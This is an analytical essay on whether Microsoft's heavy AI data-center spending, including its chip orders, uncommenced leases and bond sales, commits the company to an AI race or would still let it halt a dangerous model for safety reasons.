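The following numbers are invented for illustration. A data center costs 100, with 25 for the building and 75 for the chips, which is close to Microsoft's recent split between long-lived and short-lived assets. The project will return 150 if demand is strong and 40 if it is weak, and the two are equally likely. The example omits interest to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Plan | Result if demand is strong | Result if demand is weak | Average |
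|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to everything at once | 150 − 100 = +50 | 40 − 100 = −60 | −5 |
| Build first, buy chips only if demand is strong | 150 − 100 = +50 | −25 | +12.5 |

Committing to the building and the chips at once is a bad investment. The same project becomes a good one if Microsoft builds first and decides about the chips later, because in the weak case it loses only the cost of the building. The option to wait on the chips is worth 17.5, the difference between the two averages.

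Delaying the building as well would raise the average to 25, because Microsoft would spend nothing if demand were weak. But a building takes much longer to put up than chips take to order, and customers may not wait for it. Microsoft builds early so that it can respond when demand appears.

Staging doesn't always help this much. Trigeorgis gives the example of an oil project that costs $104 million and loses $4 million on average if the company commits the full amount at the start. Paying in two stages reduces the loss to $1.33 million but doesn't remove it, because even in the bad case the finished project would be worth nearly as much as the second payment. Staging helps most when a large part of the cost comes late and the bad outcome is very bad. Hood's description of Microsoft meets the first condition, and a collapse in demand for AI would meet the second.

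So Hood's argument is sound, within limits. A company can spend heavily on data centers and still limit its losses in a slump if it leaves the most expensive purchase, the chips, until last. For the same reason, heavy spending on buildings is weak evidence that Microsoft has committed itself to filling them with chips.

### Stopping for safety is a different decision

Suppose the building is finished but Microsoft has not yet bought the chips. It has already spent the 25, so only the remaining costs and returns matter in deciding whether to buy them.

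| Demand | Result of continuing | Result of stopping | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 − 75 = −35 | 0 | None (it avoids a loss of 35) |
| Strong | 150 − 75 = +75 | 0 | 75 |

If demand is weak, Microsoft will stop regardless of its safety doctrine. If demand is strong, stopping costs 75, and the right to buy the chips late doesn't reduce that cost. That right therefore helps Microsoft adjust to demand but not act on safety concerns, so Hood's answer can't reassure anyone who worries about whether Microsoft would give up a dangerous model that customers wanted.

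The timing is also less favorable for safety. Microsoft can learn about demand before it buys chips, from signed contracts and from customers waiting for capacity. It often can't learn whether a model is controllable until somebody has trained and tested it, which takes chips. If Microsoft has already bought the chips when it learns that a model isn't controllable, the 75 is sunk as well, and leaving the data center idle would forgo the full 150.

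Microsoft could allow for this in advance. Suppose it expects that, if demand is strong, there is a 10 percent chance it will have to stop for safety before buying the chips. The project's average value falls from 12.5 to 8.75, so it is still worth starting. It breaks even when the chance reaches one in three. A company that took its doctrine seriously could include such a figure in its plans. It would still lose the 75 if it had to stop, but it would have less reason to feel that the stop had ruined a good investment.

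Real-options theory can support caution. McDonald and Siegel's working paper opens with a government considering a canal through the Everglades, a wetland in Florida. The government can always build the canal later, but it can't restore the wetland afterwards, so the benefits should exceed the costs by a clear margin before it goes ahead. Microsoft would face the same problem with an uncontrollable model, which it could wait a year to release but might be unable to take back. But a government is supposed to count the damage to everyone, and a company that counts mainly its own profits will see less value in waiting.

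### Whether Microsoft could simply give up the profit

The best reply on management's behalf is that Microsoft can afford to lose the 75. If the data center in the example cost $10 billion, stopping would forgo $7.5 billion, or about 5 percent of Microsoft's operating income in fiscal 2026. If Microsoft had to give up the profit on everything it is buying in calendar 2026, the loss at the same proportions would be about $128 billion, or roughly four fifths of one year's operating income, spread over several years.

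Microsoft also wouldn't need to find this money quickly. A company that stops before buying the chips keeps the 75 it would have paid for them, so at first it has more cash than if it had gone ahead. The loss comes later, when it misses the revenue the chips would have brought in. Microsoft also has more financial room than some competitors. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) contrasted Microsoft's strong cash flow with its rivals' growing reliance on outside investors. In fiscal 2026 Microsoft returned more than $43 billion to shareholders through dividends and share repurchases, and it could have returned less.

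Microsoft already turns some revenue away. It gives Copilot chips before Azure customers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*. This shows that the company can leave paying customers waiting when its executives have another priority. But Microsoft does this in the hope of earning more from Copilot, so it isn't evidence that the company would give up revenue for safety.

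This reply is convincing that Microsoft could survive a spending slowdown, but much less convincing that its board would accept one for safety reasons. Every competitor slows down in a slump, whereas Microsoft might slow down alone in a safety stop, and some of the customers it turned away might never come back.

Microsoft can also reduce the loss by switching the data center to other work. On the July call Nadella said Microsoft designs its products so that "every model is substitutable." Suppose a safer model in the same data center would return 120 instead of 150. Giving up the dangerous model would then cost 30 instead of 75, whether or not Microsoft had already bought the chips. This works best when only one model is dangerous and a rival model is nearly as good. If every frontier model had the same problem, Microsoft would have to use older ones, and the cost of stopping would depend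 on how much customers would still pay for them.

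## The case that the spending ties Microsoft to selling computing power, not to leading in models

The third position is that the spending commits Microsoft to selling computing power, but not to building the best model. If Microsoft can switch its data centers from one model to another, it may not matter much to the company whose model is best. It earns money whether customers use its computing power to run a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, the French company Mistral or Microsoft itself, much as a supermarket earns money whether shoppers buy a famous brand or the store's own cheaper version.

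On this view, the data centers put Microsoft under heavy pressure to find customers but very little pressure to build the world's most capable model.

### How Microsoft makes models interchangeable

Businesses that build their own AI applications on Azure mostly use Foundry, a service with more than 120,000 customers that offers the whole model catalog. On Microsoft's October 2026 earnings call, Nadella said that 90 percent of Copilot queries use an automatic mode, which picks a model for each task based on quality, speed and cost.

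Switching models is easy because Microsoft keeps the model separate from the "harness," the software around it that supplies tools, memory and the customer's data. A company that keeps its records and instructions in the harness can change models without rebuilding the application. On Microsoft's July call, Nadella said that Copilot works this way and that other companies should build their systems the same way. He cited the recent break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a reason not to depend on one supplier, because a company might need a second model to repair damage the first had caused.

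Many tasks don't need a frontier model. According to Nadella, a small model called MAI-Code-1-Flash does the most common jobs in Excel about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and costs much less to run. The consumer goods company Unilever first used a frontier model in its system for taking orders and settling disputes, and has since brought in an MAI model trained on records of the system's work. Hood told investors in July that demand for Azure was growing whichever model customers chose.

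But Microsoft does gain from having a frontier model on its machines. Model providers usually charge by the token, a piece of text roughly as long as a short word, and in the September 2026 quarter Microsoft earned more per token than it had expected. Hood linked this to high-quality models on which the company made good margins, and Nadella credited big advances in OpenAI's models. The third position is consistent with this gain, because it only requires that somebody else can build the model.

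### The plan to follow a few months behind

Nadella stated this strategy most clearly on the October call. He said Microsoft wants its MAI models to match the leading models within three to six months of their release, at a fraction of the training cost, and that it wants to pass the savings on to customers.

On the same call he said he wants many ordinary companies as customers and will sell to very large buyers only at the right price. A company can show a few quarters of growth by selling a lot of capacity to four buyers, he said, but "that's not a business as far as I'm concerned." The two remarks fit together, since a bank that automates its loan paperwork probably cares more about cost and reliability than about having the newest model. But very large buyers evidently still meet his price, because Hood reported a large new Azure commitment that quarter.

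Following is cheaper than leading partly because the leader pays for the experiments that fail. Suleyman made this argument in April 2025, in an interview reported in NBC San Diego's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*. He called the approach "off-frontier" and said Microsoft's strategy was to "play a very tight second" because frontier models took so much capital. He thought leading would waste Microsoft's large stock of processors, whereas the argument that spending commits Microsoft to racing relies on that stock being a reason to lead.

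Microsoft now has some evidence that it can follow the leading models using less computing power. In October 2026 it finished pre-training MAI-Base-2. Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns patterns from a huge body of text and other data. Suleyman told employees that MAI-Base-2 outperformed the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the computing power to train, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. The comparison drew on confidential information that Microsoft holds about OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol was already in use in July, while MAI-Base-2 still needed further training before it could become a product, which is consistent with Microsoft being several months behind.

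### What the OpenAI contract ruled out

When Suleyman praised second place in April 2025, Microsoft's contract barred it from trying for first. He later told Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, that the cap on the size of its models was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. It is therefore hard to know how much of his earlier enthusiasm for coming second was strategy rather than acceptance of the contract's terms.

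OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed the change in a joint statement on October 28, 2025, announcing that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties" (OpenAI, 2025). The word "now" implies that it couldn't before, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) likewise reported that Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI. The ban would have lasted until 2030, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder.

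The companies kept one limit but loosened it. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, the models must stay under a ceiling on computing power. But the companies set that ceiling well above what anyone was using to train leading models at the time.

The "AGI clause," whose history the programmer Simon Willison has followed, was separate from the ban. It let Microsoft keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI achieved AGI. Under the two terms, Microsoft could lose those rights just as OpenAI's models became most valuable, and it couldn't build a replacement until 2030. A company in that position would want a new contract regardless of how much it had spent on data centers.

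The end of the contract's ban, rather than any particular level of spending, decided when Microsoft began building its own frontier models. Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team on November 6, 2025, nine days after the joint statement, when the heavy spending was already well under way. The spending alone had not led Microsoft to start earlier, but the contract is the obvious reason, so the spending may have been creating pressure all along.

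They also don't explain why Microsoft wanted the ban lifted. The best evidence comes from Nadella's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. GeekWire reported that the court saw an April 2022 email in which Nadella worried that Microsoft would become IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. (IBM chose Microsoft to supply the operating system for its personal computer in the early 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with most of the power and profit.) Nadella testified that Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" to OpenAI. He wrote the email months before ChatGPT's release set off the spending boom, so his wish for independence can't have started with the boom.

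Microsoft's rivalry with OpenAI gave Suleyman more reasons to want Microsoft to rely less on OpenAI. Microsoft added OpenAI to its official list of competitors in July 2024, and in January 2025 OpenAI announced that it was working with Oracle, another cloud company, on a $500 billion data-center project called Stargate. By that April, Suleyman was calling it "absolutely mission-critical" for Microsoft to become self-sufficient in AI eventually, according to NBC San Diego.

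### Whether the spending made independence necessary

A defender of the racing argument could accept this history and still blame the spending. Nadella may have worried about OpenAI in 2022, but such a worry becomes urgent once a company has $100 billion of servers that depend on a supplier's models, because the supplier could raise its prices or take its best work to a rival cloud.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a customer will pay $10 for a task done by a supplier's leading model, and the computing costs Microsoft $4. If no other model will do, the supplier can demand almost all of the remaining $6. But if Microsoft has its own model, for which the customer would pay $8 and the computing cost is the same, it could earn $4 without the supplier. Microsoft will then refuse any deal that leaves it with less than $4, so the supplier can get at most $2. Microsoft's model protects that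 $4 of profit on every task, even if customers rarely use it.

The more tasks Microsoft's data centers handle, the more this protection is worth, so the spending strengthens the case for Microsoft to have a good substitute for the leading model, though not the best model. Nadella describes roughly this strategy. Raising the value of Microsoft's own model from $8 to $10 would add at most $2 per task, and closing the last of the gap is likely to be the most expensive part of catching up. The example leaves out rival clouds, which might sell the leading model so cheaply that customers lost interest in Microsoft's substitute. That would push Microsoft to keep the gap small.

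The danger from OpenAI was also smaller than this argument suggests. The agreement that freed Microsoft to pursue AGI also extended its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models built after AGI. When the companies amended the agreement again in April 2026, Microsoft lost its exclusivity but kept the license through 2032 and stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. Microsoft writes off its servers over six years at most, so those it buys in 2026 will be fully written off by about the time the license ends. The buildings will last much longer, which gives Microsoft a reason to prepare for the years after 2032 but doesn't explain why it set up a superintelligence team within nine days of being freed to pursue AGI.

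Nadella testified that in 2022 Microsoft couldn't build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it gave OpenAI scarce computing power that its own AI teams could have used. A much larger fleet has since removed that obstacle to independence. Independence has also added to the spending, because the new team needed significant investments in chips, according to Goldman and Kahn. It seems likely that Microsoft wanted independence first, that the contract delayed it, and that the spending then made it practical and somewhat more valuable.

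### Why a close follower may still be racing

A target of three to six months behind the leaders looks a lot like racing, because Microsoft would have to speed up if OpenAI and Anthropic did. If Microsoft needed nine months to show that a new kind of model was controllable, it would have to miss its target or release the model without finishing that work.

Microsoft's executives don't always sound content to stay a few months behind the frontier. Nadella said in October 2025 that the company had to fund its own models because "in the long run that's what's going to differentiate us," CRN reported. About a week later, Suleyman wanted a team focused on "the absolute frontier." *Microsoft gains AGI independence under new deal with OpenAI* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that he said Microsoft must train frontier models of all sizes with its own data and computing power. He told Axios that "we are accelerationists,"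 though he wanted some constraints, and that Microsoft was pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make themselves more capable. By June 2026, he was promising in a Semafor interview that Microsoft would catch up, and he described its goal as being the cheapest company on the frontier.

A close follower could also make the leaders less careful. Suppose a leading model earns an extra $1 billion for each month it has no equal. If the nearest rival is a year behind, the leader can expect an extra $12 billion and might spend a few more months on testing. If Microsoft will have an equally good, cheaper model in three months, the lead is worth only $3 billion, and the leader has to release its next model soon to regain it. Armstrong and colleagues' race model leads to the same conclusion. But a smaller reward might instead persuade some companies that leading isn't worth the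 cost, which would slow the race. It's hard to say which effect would be larger.

The first reply in Microsoft's defense is that a follower can learn from the leader's mistakes. If a new model proves dangerous soon after its release, Microsoft has a few months to find out why before it finishes its own equivalent. This advantage is real but limited. It doesn't help with dangers that take longer to appear or that arise while Microsoft is training its own model, and it helps only if Microsoft is willing to change its plans.

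A better reply is that Microsoft's business could withstand missing the target. If the MAI models slipped to a year behind, Microsoft could run more of Copilot on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its costs would probably rise and it would have less bargaining power, but its data centers would stay busy. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such fallback, since their business is selling their own models. So a three-to-six-month target may well amount to racing, but the data-center spending doesn't commit Microsoft to meeting it.

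Microsoft's current position is a poor test of its intentions. Suleyman told Axios in November 2025 that his team would need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models, so for now Microsoft trails partly because it can't yet lead. If the third position is right, Microsoft should stay in second place even once it can take first. Microsoft AI's November 2026 announcement, *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), at least still advertised the models partly on price.

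### Racing through OpenAI and Anthropic

The second objection is more serious, because it applies even if Microsoft never builds a frontier model. Microsoft rents computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both trying to build the most capable models they can. It also owns part of both businesses and sells their models, so it has some responsibility for how fast they develop them. Nadella's testimony gives a clear example, in which Microsoft slowed its own AI research to speed up OpenAI's.

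Microsoft also profits when the AI companies that rent its computing power make progress. An analyst on Microsoft's October 2026 call said OpenAI accounted for 11 percent of the quarter's revenue, which would be about $10 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, and its investment in Anthropic produced a gain of $3.2 billion in the June 2026 quarter. OpenAI will also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030. Those payments have an overall cap, which GeekWire noted The Information had put at $38 billion. The value of Microsoft's OpenAI stake has no cap, so Microsoft gains if a more capable model makes OpenAI worth more, even if Microsoft didn't train that model.

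Defenders of Microsoft can reply that if it refused to rent computing power to a laboratory, the laboratory would rent it elsewhere. OpenAI already works with Oracle, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing business in October 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported that the April amendment allowed OpenAI to make deals with Amazon and other rival clouds. If Microsoft refused a laboratory 100,000 processors and the laboratory found 70,000 elsewhere, the laboratory would be only 30,000 short.

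This reply is weaker when computing power is scarce, and Hood keeps telling investors that demand exceeds supply. That makes it hard for Microsoft to argue that its own capacity makes no difference. A laboratory that loses a large supplier may wait a long time for a replacement. Any processors it did find might come at the expense of another laboratory, so the industry as a whole would still have less computing power for frontier models.

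Another reply is that much of the rented capacity goes to answering customers' questions rather than training new models. That is a fair point about any single processor, but the revenue from those customers helps pay for the next training run.

The racing-by-proxy objection is therefore a sound criticism of Microsoft's claim to stand outside the race, but it does less to show that the spending leaves Microsoft no choice. Customers of every kind are waiting for capacity, so Microsoft could offer much of its uncommitted computing power to banks and hospitals, and Nadella says he would prefer that kind of business. Each time Microsoft signs a new contract with a frontier laboratory, it chooses to help that laboratory go faster. After signing, though, it owes the laboratory that capacity for years, and the contract's terms would determine whether Microsoft could withdraw the capacity over a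 dangerous model.

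## How much of the committed money could still be stopped

Microsoft's contracts with landlords and suppliers bind it much as its contracts with AI laboratories do. If it decided to build no more AI data centers, it would still owe money for what it has already ordered and rented. Its fiscal 2026 annual report gives enough detail to sort these obligations by how hard they would be to escape.

### What Microsoft has spent, signed and planned

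The table's figures are in billions of dollars as of June 30, 2026, except for the last row, which is Hood's forecast from October. The other figures come from Microsoft's annual report, either directly or by subtraction.

| Status | Item | Total | Due by June 2027 | Could Microsoft still stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spent | Land, buildings, servers and other equipment it owns, after write-offs | 245.8 | – | No, but it can change their use |
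| Signed | Equipment orders and supply contracts | 194.1 | 169.0 | In part |
| Signed | Construction | 34.6 | 29.8 | In part |
| Signed | Leases already under way | 114.4 | 13.2 | Seldom |
| Signed | Leases not yet begun | 329.1 | 19.2 | Seldom |
| Signed | Debt and interest | 71.7 | 10.7 | No |
| Planned | Capex, October to December 2026 | over 50 | over 50 | Only what it has not yet ordered |

The signed items add up to the $743.8 billion of contractual obligations mentioned earlier. Leases make up $443.5 billion of that, including $329.1 billion for leases that have not yet started.

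The balance sheet shows $313.1 billion of property and equipment, more than the table, because accountants treat finance leases as purchases. The table counts $67.3 billion of that property under leases because Microsoft still owes rent on it. The planned spending also overlaps with the signed items, since much of it will pay for equipment Microsoft has already ordered.

The money Microsoft has already spent still reduces its reported profit as the assets depreciate. Depreciation rose from $15.2 billion in fiscal 2024 to $34.3 billion in fiscal 2026. It will keep rising for a while even if Microsoft buys nothing more, because the newest servers have not yet been depreciated for a full year.

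### How late Microsoft really orders its processors

Hood's argument that Microsoft can slow down depends on its buying processors late. The annual report suggests that "late" means about a year ahead.

If capex merely stayed at about $50 billion a quarter after September 2026, it would total about $195 billion for fiscal 2027. The day before that year began, Microsoft had already signed orders, supply contracts and construction contracts worth about $199 billion that fell due within the year. The two totals aren't fully comparable, because capex includes finance leases and the supply contracts may include things like electricity that don't count as capex. Even so, Microsoft had apparently committed to most of the year's spending before the year started.

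Only about $30 billion of the orders and construction contracts fell due after June 2027, so Microsoft had signed for very little of the equipment it might want in fiscal 2028. Hood's claim holds up well for that year and later ones.

Microsoft may be able to cancel some of the orders due sooner. An open purchase order covers goods that haven't arrived yet, and a buyer can sometimes cancel or postpone it. A take-or-pay contract obliges the buyer to pay even if it never takes the goods. Microsoft reports the two as a single figure, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $194.1 billion it could avoid paying.

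Microsoft also has money tied up further back in the supply chain. At the end of June 2026, other companies owed it $27.8 billion in connection with the purchase of server components, up from $8.2 billion a year earlier. It had also set aside $11.3 billion in investments under an agreement with a supplier. These sums suggest that when components are scarce, Microsoft has to commit earlier than Hood's account implies. Microsoft also owed $26.7 billion for property and equipment it had already received.

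Canceling an order is probably easier when demand is strong. A chipmaker with other buyers waiting can sell them Microsoft's processors, so it has little reason to insist on payment. In a slump it would have no other buyer and would hold Microsoft to the contract. Microsoft's safety doctrine is tested when demand is strong, so the company could get out of its existing orders for less money then than in the slump Hood was asked about, although it would give up more profit.

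### The leases that have not begun

Uncommenced leases are the largest item and have grown fastest. Microsoft had $92.7 billion of them in June 2025. They had reached $196.6 billion by March 2026, according to 钟 (2026), in *微软第四财季新增数据中心租约超1300亿美元，AI算力扩张加速*, a Chinese report on the filing, and $329.1 billion by June. The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026) reported that last increase. It was the quarter's biggest commitment, more than three times the quarter's capex of $41 billion, and the capex figures do not include it.

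The leases begin between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033 and run for one to 20 years. Microsoft says "some arrangements" depend on "certain contractual conditions being met." It mentioned no such conditions in its note a year earlier, when the total was $92.7 billion. BTW Media points out that Microsoft hasn't disclosed how much of the current total is conditional or who the landlords are.

Microsoft hasn't described the conditions either. A lease on an unfinished data center might, for example, require the landlord to secure a power supply or finish the building by a certain date. Conditions like these would let Microsoft leave if the landlord failed to meet them, but not because it had decided that a model was too dangerous to build. So the conditional leases may make the true commitment smaller than $329.1 billion without giving Microsoft any more freedom to act on its safety doctrine.

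Microsoft has slightly more freedom to stop paying for leases already under way. Some include an option to end the lease within a year, but most of the money is in longer leases. Weighted by size, Microsoft's finance leases have an average of 13 years left, and its operating leases have six.

A tenant that can't end a lease can often find someone to take it over. This too would be easiest when demand was strong, since other cloud companies and AI laboratories would want the space. Microsoft might then lose very little on the rent. But if the new tenant was a rival laboratory, the building would still speed up AI development, so the transfer may do little for safety.

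### Why capex has become a poor guide

Microsoft's capex rose from $24.2 billion in the June 2025 quarter to $34.9 billion in the September quarter, GeekWire reported. The next table compares the September quarter with the two most recent ones, in billions of dollars. The split between short-lived and long-lived assets is approximate because Microsoft gives only a rough share.

| Quarter ending | Capex | Short-lived share | Short-lived assets | Long-lived assets |
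|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 34.9 | about half | 17 | 17 |
| June 2026 | 41 | about two thirds | 27 | 14 |
| September 2026 | 45.2 | about three quarters | 34 | 11 |

Microsoft's spending on processors and servers doubled in a year, while its spending on buildings and other long-lived assets fell by about a third. 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, interpreted the shift as Microsoft prioritizing infrastructure that quickly produces revenue. The shift could also suggest that Microsoft's spending is getting easier to reverse, since servers wear out sooner than buildings.

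Much of the latest shift is probably an effect of accounting. The longer building lives that Microsoft adopted on July 1, 2026, take many future leases out of capex. The usual threshold for a finance lease is 75 percent of a building's life. For a building that lasts 15 years, any lease longer than about 11 years passes that test. For one that lasts 25, only a lease of about 19 years or more does. (A lease can also qualify on other grounds, such as the total value of the rent.)

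The change took effect halfway through the year, so the whole $15 billion drop in the forecast for calendar 2026, from about $190 billion to about $175 billion, came out of the last two quarters. If half of that $15 billion belonged to the September quarter, capex on the old basis would have been about $52.7 billion, with short-lived assets making up 64 percent, almost exactly their share in the previous three quarters. On this estimate, Microsoft's mix of servers and buildings had hardly changed.

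The further drop to about $170 billion is due to late deliveries, which Hood now expects in the first half of 2027, so neither revision was a cut in Microsoft's plans. The figures cover calendar 2026, though some news outlets have reported them as forecasts for fiscal 2027. Spending in fiscal 2027, which ends in June 2027, will probably be much higher, given the $195 billion estimate above.

PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) focused on how longer lifespans help profits. A data center that costs $15 billion reduces profit by $1 billion a year if Microsoft depreciates it over 15 years, but by only $0.6 billion a year over 25, though it pays the same cash either way. But with slower depreciation, the building would still be on the books at $12 billion after five years instead of $10 billion, so abandoning it then would mean reporting a larger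 loss. Executives don't like announcing large write-offs, even though the larger loss shouldn't matter to a rational board.

Capex also includes money Microsoft has not yet paid. When a finance lease begins, Microsoft adds the full principal to capex at once, even though it will pay the rent over many years. Such leases accounted for $7.4 billion of the $45.2 billion in capex in the September quarter. An operating lease of the same size would have added nothing. The leases that have not yet begun are therefore a better measure than capex of how far Microsoft has committed itself.

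### What the new leases would cost each year

Microsoft would pay about $22 billion a year if all the leases that have not yet started went ahead and ran for 15 years at a constant rent. That is 14 percent of its operating income in fiscal 2026. If the leases averaged ten years instead, it would pay $32.9 billion a year, or 21 percent.

The shorter average may be more accurate for the next few years. Microsoft expects to pay $32.4 billion on all its leases in fiscal 2027. Only $13.2 billion of that is for leases already under way, so the other $19.2 billion must be for leases that hadn't begun when the year started. That is nearly as much as the 15-year estimate gives for annual payments once every lease has begun, even though some won't begin until fiscal 2033. One likely explanation is that part of the $329.1 billion is for AI processors rented from other companies, on much shorter terms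 than buildings. If so, payments would peak in the late 2020s and then fall.

Either way, Microsoft would lose the full amount only if the leased buildings and equipment earned nothing at all.

### Two-year contracts and fifteen-year leases

By the end of September 2026, customers had promised Microsoft $677 billion of future revenue, 73 percent more than a year earlier. That is close to the $743.8 billion Microsoft owed under its own contracts in June, but the two amounts aren't directly comparable because the $677 billion is revenue, not profit. Microsoft has to pay for electricity, staff and much else before any of that revenue can cover what it owes under those contracts.

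The timing is a bigger problem, because the contracts last 2.3 years on average while the leases run for up to 20. If a typical new lease runs for 15 years and Microsoft fills the building on the first day with customers on 2.3-year contracts, 12.7 years of rent, or 85 percent of the total, will remain when those contracts end. At that rate, about $279 billion of the rent on all the uncommenced leases has no customer yet committed to paying for it. Microsoft would need between six and seven consecutive rounds of contracts to cover a full 15-year lease.

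The estimate is crude, because customers who reserve large amounts of AI capacity probably sign for longer than average. Anthropic's commitment, for example, runs until 2033. The part of RPO that Microsoft expects to earn more than a year from now also nearly doubled in the year to September 2026, so the gap may be narrowing. But even a seven-year contract covers less than half of a 15-year lease.

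This mismatch makes it cheaper for Microsoft to stop serving its customers, but leaves it owing rent after they are gone. Because the customers' contracts are short, Microsoft could decline to renew most of them within two or three years without breaking a promise or owing compensation. If customers had signed for 15 years, Microsoft would be safe from a slump, but it would have promised them service for just as long, whatever it learned about its models in the meantime.

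### What Microsoft could halt, and how soon

Within a quarter, Microsoft could stop adding to its commitments by signing no new leases, placing no new orders and starting no new buildings. Pausing new leases might matter most, judging by the quarter to June 2026. Microsoft could also move existing processors to different work where customers' contracts allowed. But it could do little about deliveries already on their way, and its payments would hardly fall at first.

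Microsoft could halt nearly all its equipment purchases and most of its own construction within two years. Nearly nine tenths of the orders and construction contracts it had signed by June 2026 fall due by June 2027. It will have placed more orders since, which extends its commitments, but each new order probably commits it for only a year or so. By the end of those two years, a good part of its current customer contracts would also have ended, and it could choose not to replace its older servers, which would be near the end of their lives.

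Microsoft couldn't halt its rent and debt payments. Of the payments due after June 2027, $411.1 billion is for leases, $61 billion is for debt and interest, and $30 billion is for everything else. Microsoft might escape some of the leases if landlords missed their conditions, and it could pass others on to new tenants, but it can't count on either. The leases are therefore a better guide than the processors to how tightly the spending binds Microsoft, even though the processors take up most of the capex.

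### Whether the fixed part threatens Microsoft or only its profit

Microsoft still pays for its data centers from the cash its business generates, but it has less left over than before. Its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after paying for property and equipment, fell from $74 billion in fiscal 2024 to $72 billion in fiscal 2025 and $67 billion in fiscal 2026, even though cash from operations rose by more than half over the same period. The fiscal 2026 figure excludes $19.9 billion of other investment outlays, mainly to help obtain components. After dividends and share repurchases, Microsoft's cash and short-term investments fell from $94.6 billion to $76.8 billion over the year.

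In the September 2026 quarter, Microsoft's operations brought in $58 billion in cash, and it paid $39.4 billion for property and equipment, which left $18.6 billion. It returned $10.2 billion of that to shareholders, according to its results. Hood told investors that free cash flow would stay positive for the whole of fiscal 2027, and that Microsoft would seek other funding "when we believe it is attractive to do so."

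Microsoft found the borrowing terms attractive almost at once. It had not yet turned to the debt markets at the time of the earnings call, according to AlphaSense's summary, *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. The next day, *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026) reported plans for the company's first US investment-grade bond sale in more than nine years. Microsoft then priced $25 billion of senior unsecured notes (dpa-AFX, *Microsoft Prices $25 Bln Of Senior Unsecured Notes Offering*, 2026). *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026) tied the sale directly to the data centers, though Microsoft can use the money for any corporate purpose.

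Investors asked to buy over $100 billion of the bonds, more than four times the amount on offer, according to the Swedish report Söderlund (2026), *Storslam för Microsoft*. InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on Bloomberg, noted that Microsoft and Johnson & Johnson are the only public American companies with a AAA credit rating, the highest. It also reported that analysts thought the longest bonds, at 40 years, might pay more than 6 percent. If the whole $25 billion cost 6 percent, the interest would be $1.5 billion a year, or about 1 percent of operating income. The bonds add little to what Microsoft owes, and the ease of the sale is good evidence that lenders don't expect it to fail. They are warier of some of its competitors. The cost of insuring against a default by Oracle had risen to about 2.75 percent of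 the debt a year, according to InternetUA.

Even if its business stopped growing, Microsoft could pay everything due in fiscal 2027 with the help of its new bonds. The signed obligations came to $241.9 billion, and property and equipment it had received but not paid for brings the total to $268.6 billion. Microsoft would have the $182.9 billion that operations brought in during fiscal 2026, plus about $73 billion of cash and short-term investments it was free to use. That leaves a shortfall of about $13 billion, which the new bonds would more than cover. The real gap would be smaller, because the cash from operations already has some of the same rent and interest deducted. But little would be left for dividends and share repurchases.

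The test of profit is harsher still. Suppose that Microsoft takes delivery of everything it has signed for and never uses any of it, while the rest of the business goes on earning what it did in fiscal 2026. Writing off $194.1 billion of orders over six years costs $32.4 billion a year. Construction adds $1.4 billion a year over 25 years, and the new leases add $21.9 billion. The total is about $56 billion a year, which would leave operating income at roughly $100 billion. Even if the division that contained Azure in fiscal 2026 also made no profit at all, Microsoft would still earn about $43 billion. (Some servers wear out in less than six years, and idle machines can lead to other costs, so the true figures could be somewhat worse.)

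Even under these extreme assumptions, Microsoft stays solvent, though its fixed commitments threaten its profit. A board that refused to stop for safety reasons therefore could not fairly claim that stopping would bankrupt the company. It could say that stopping might cost shareholders tens of billions of dollars a year, and many boards would consider that a good enough reason to continue.

This answer applies only to Microsoft's commitments as of June 2026. Leases that had not yet commenced grew to about three and a half times their previous level in a year. Another such increase would bring them to nearly $1.2 trillion, or about $78 billion a year over 15 years, which is half of Microsoft's operating income in fiscal 2026. Profits would presumably grow too, and nothing suggests that Microsoft plans to sign leases at that rate. But every quarter like the one ending in June 2026 makes it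 more expensive to stop later.

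## What the 2025 lease cancellations and the CEO's caution show

In late 2024 and early 2025, Microsoft dropped or postponed data center projects in several countries while its rivals were building as fast as they could. If its spending left it no choice but to race, it shouldn't have been able to hold back like this.

### The pauses of early 2025

The first public sign came from Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where Microsoft was building a $3.3 billion campus. ENR's *Microsoft Pauses Construction of Portions of $3.3B Wisconsin Data Center* (2025) reported that the company had stopped early work on the second phase while it reviewed "scope and recent changes in technology." The first phase went ahead. The trade publication DCD reported that builders kept working at a 215-acre site but stopped on plots of 115 and 791 acres, and suggested that Microsoft might be redesigning the cooling.

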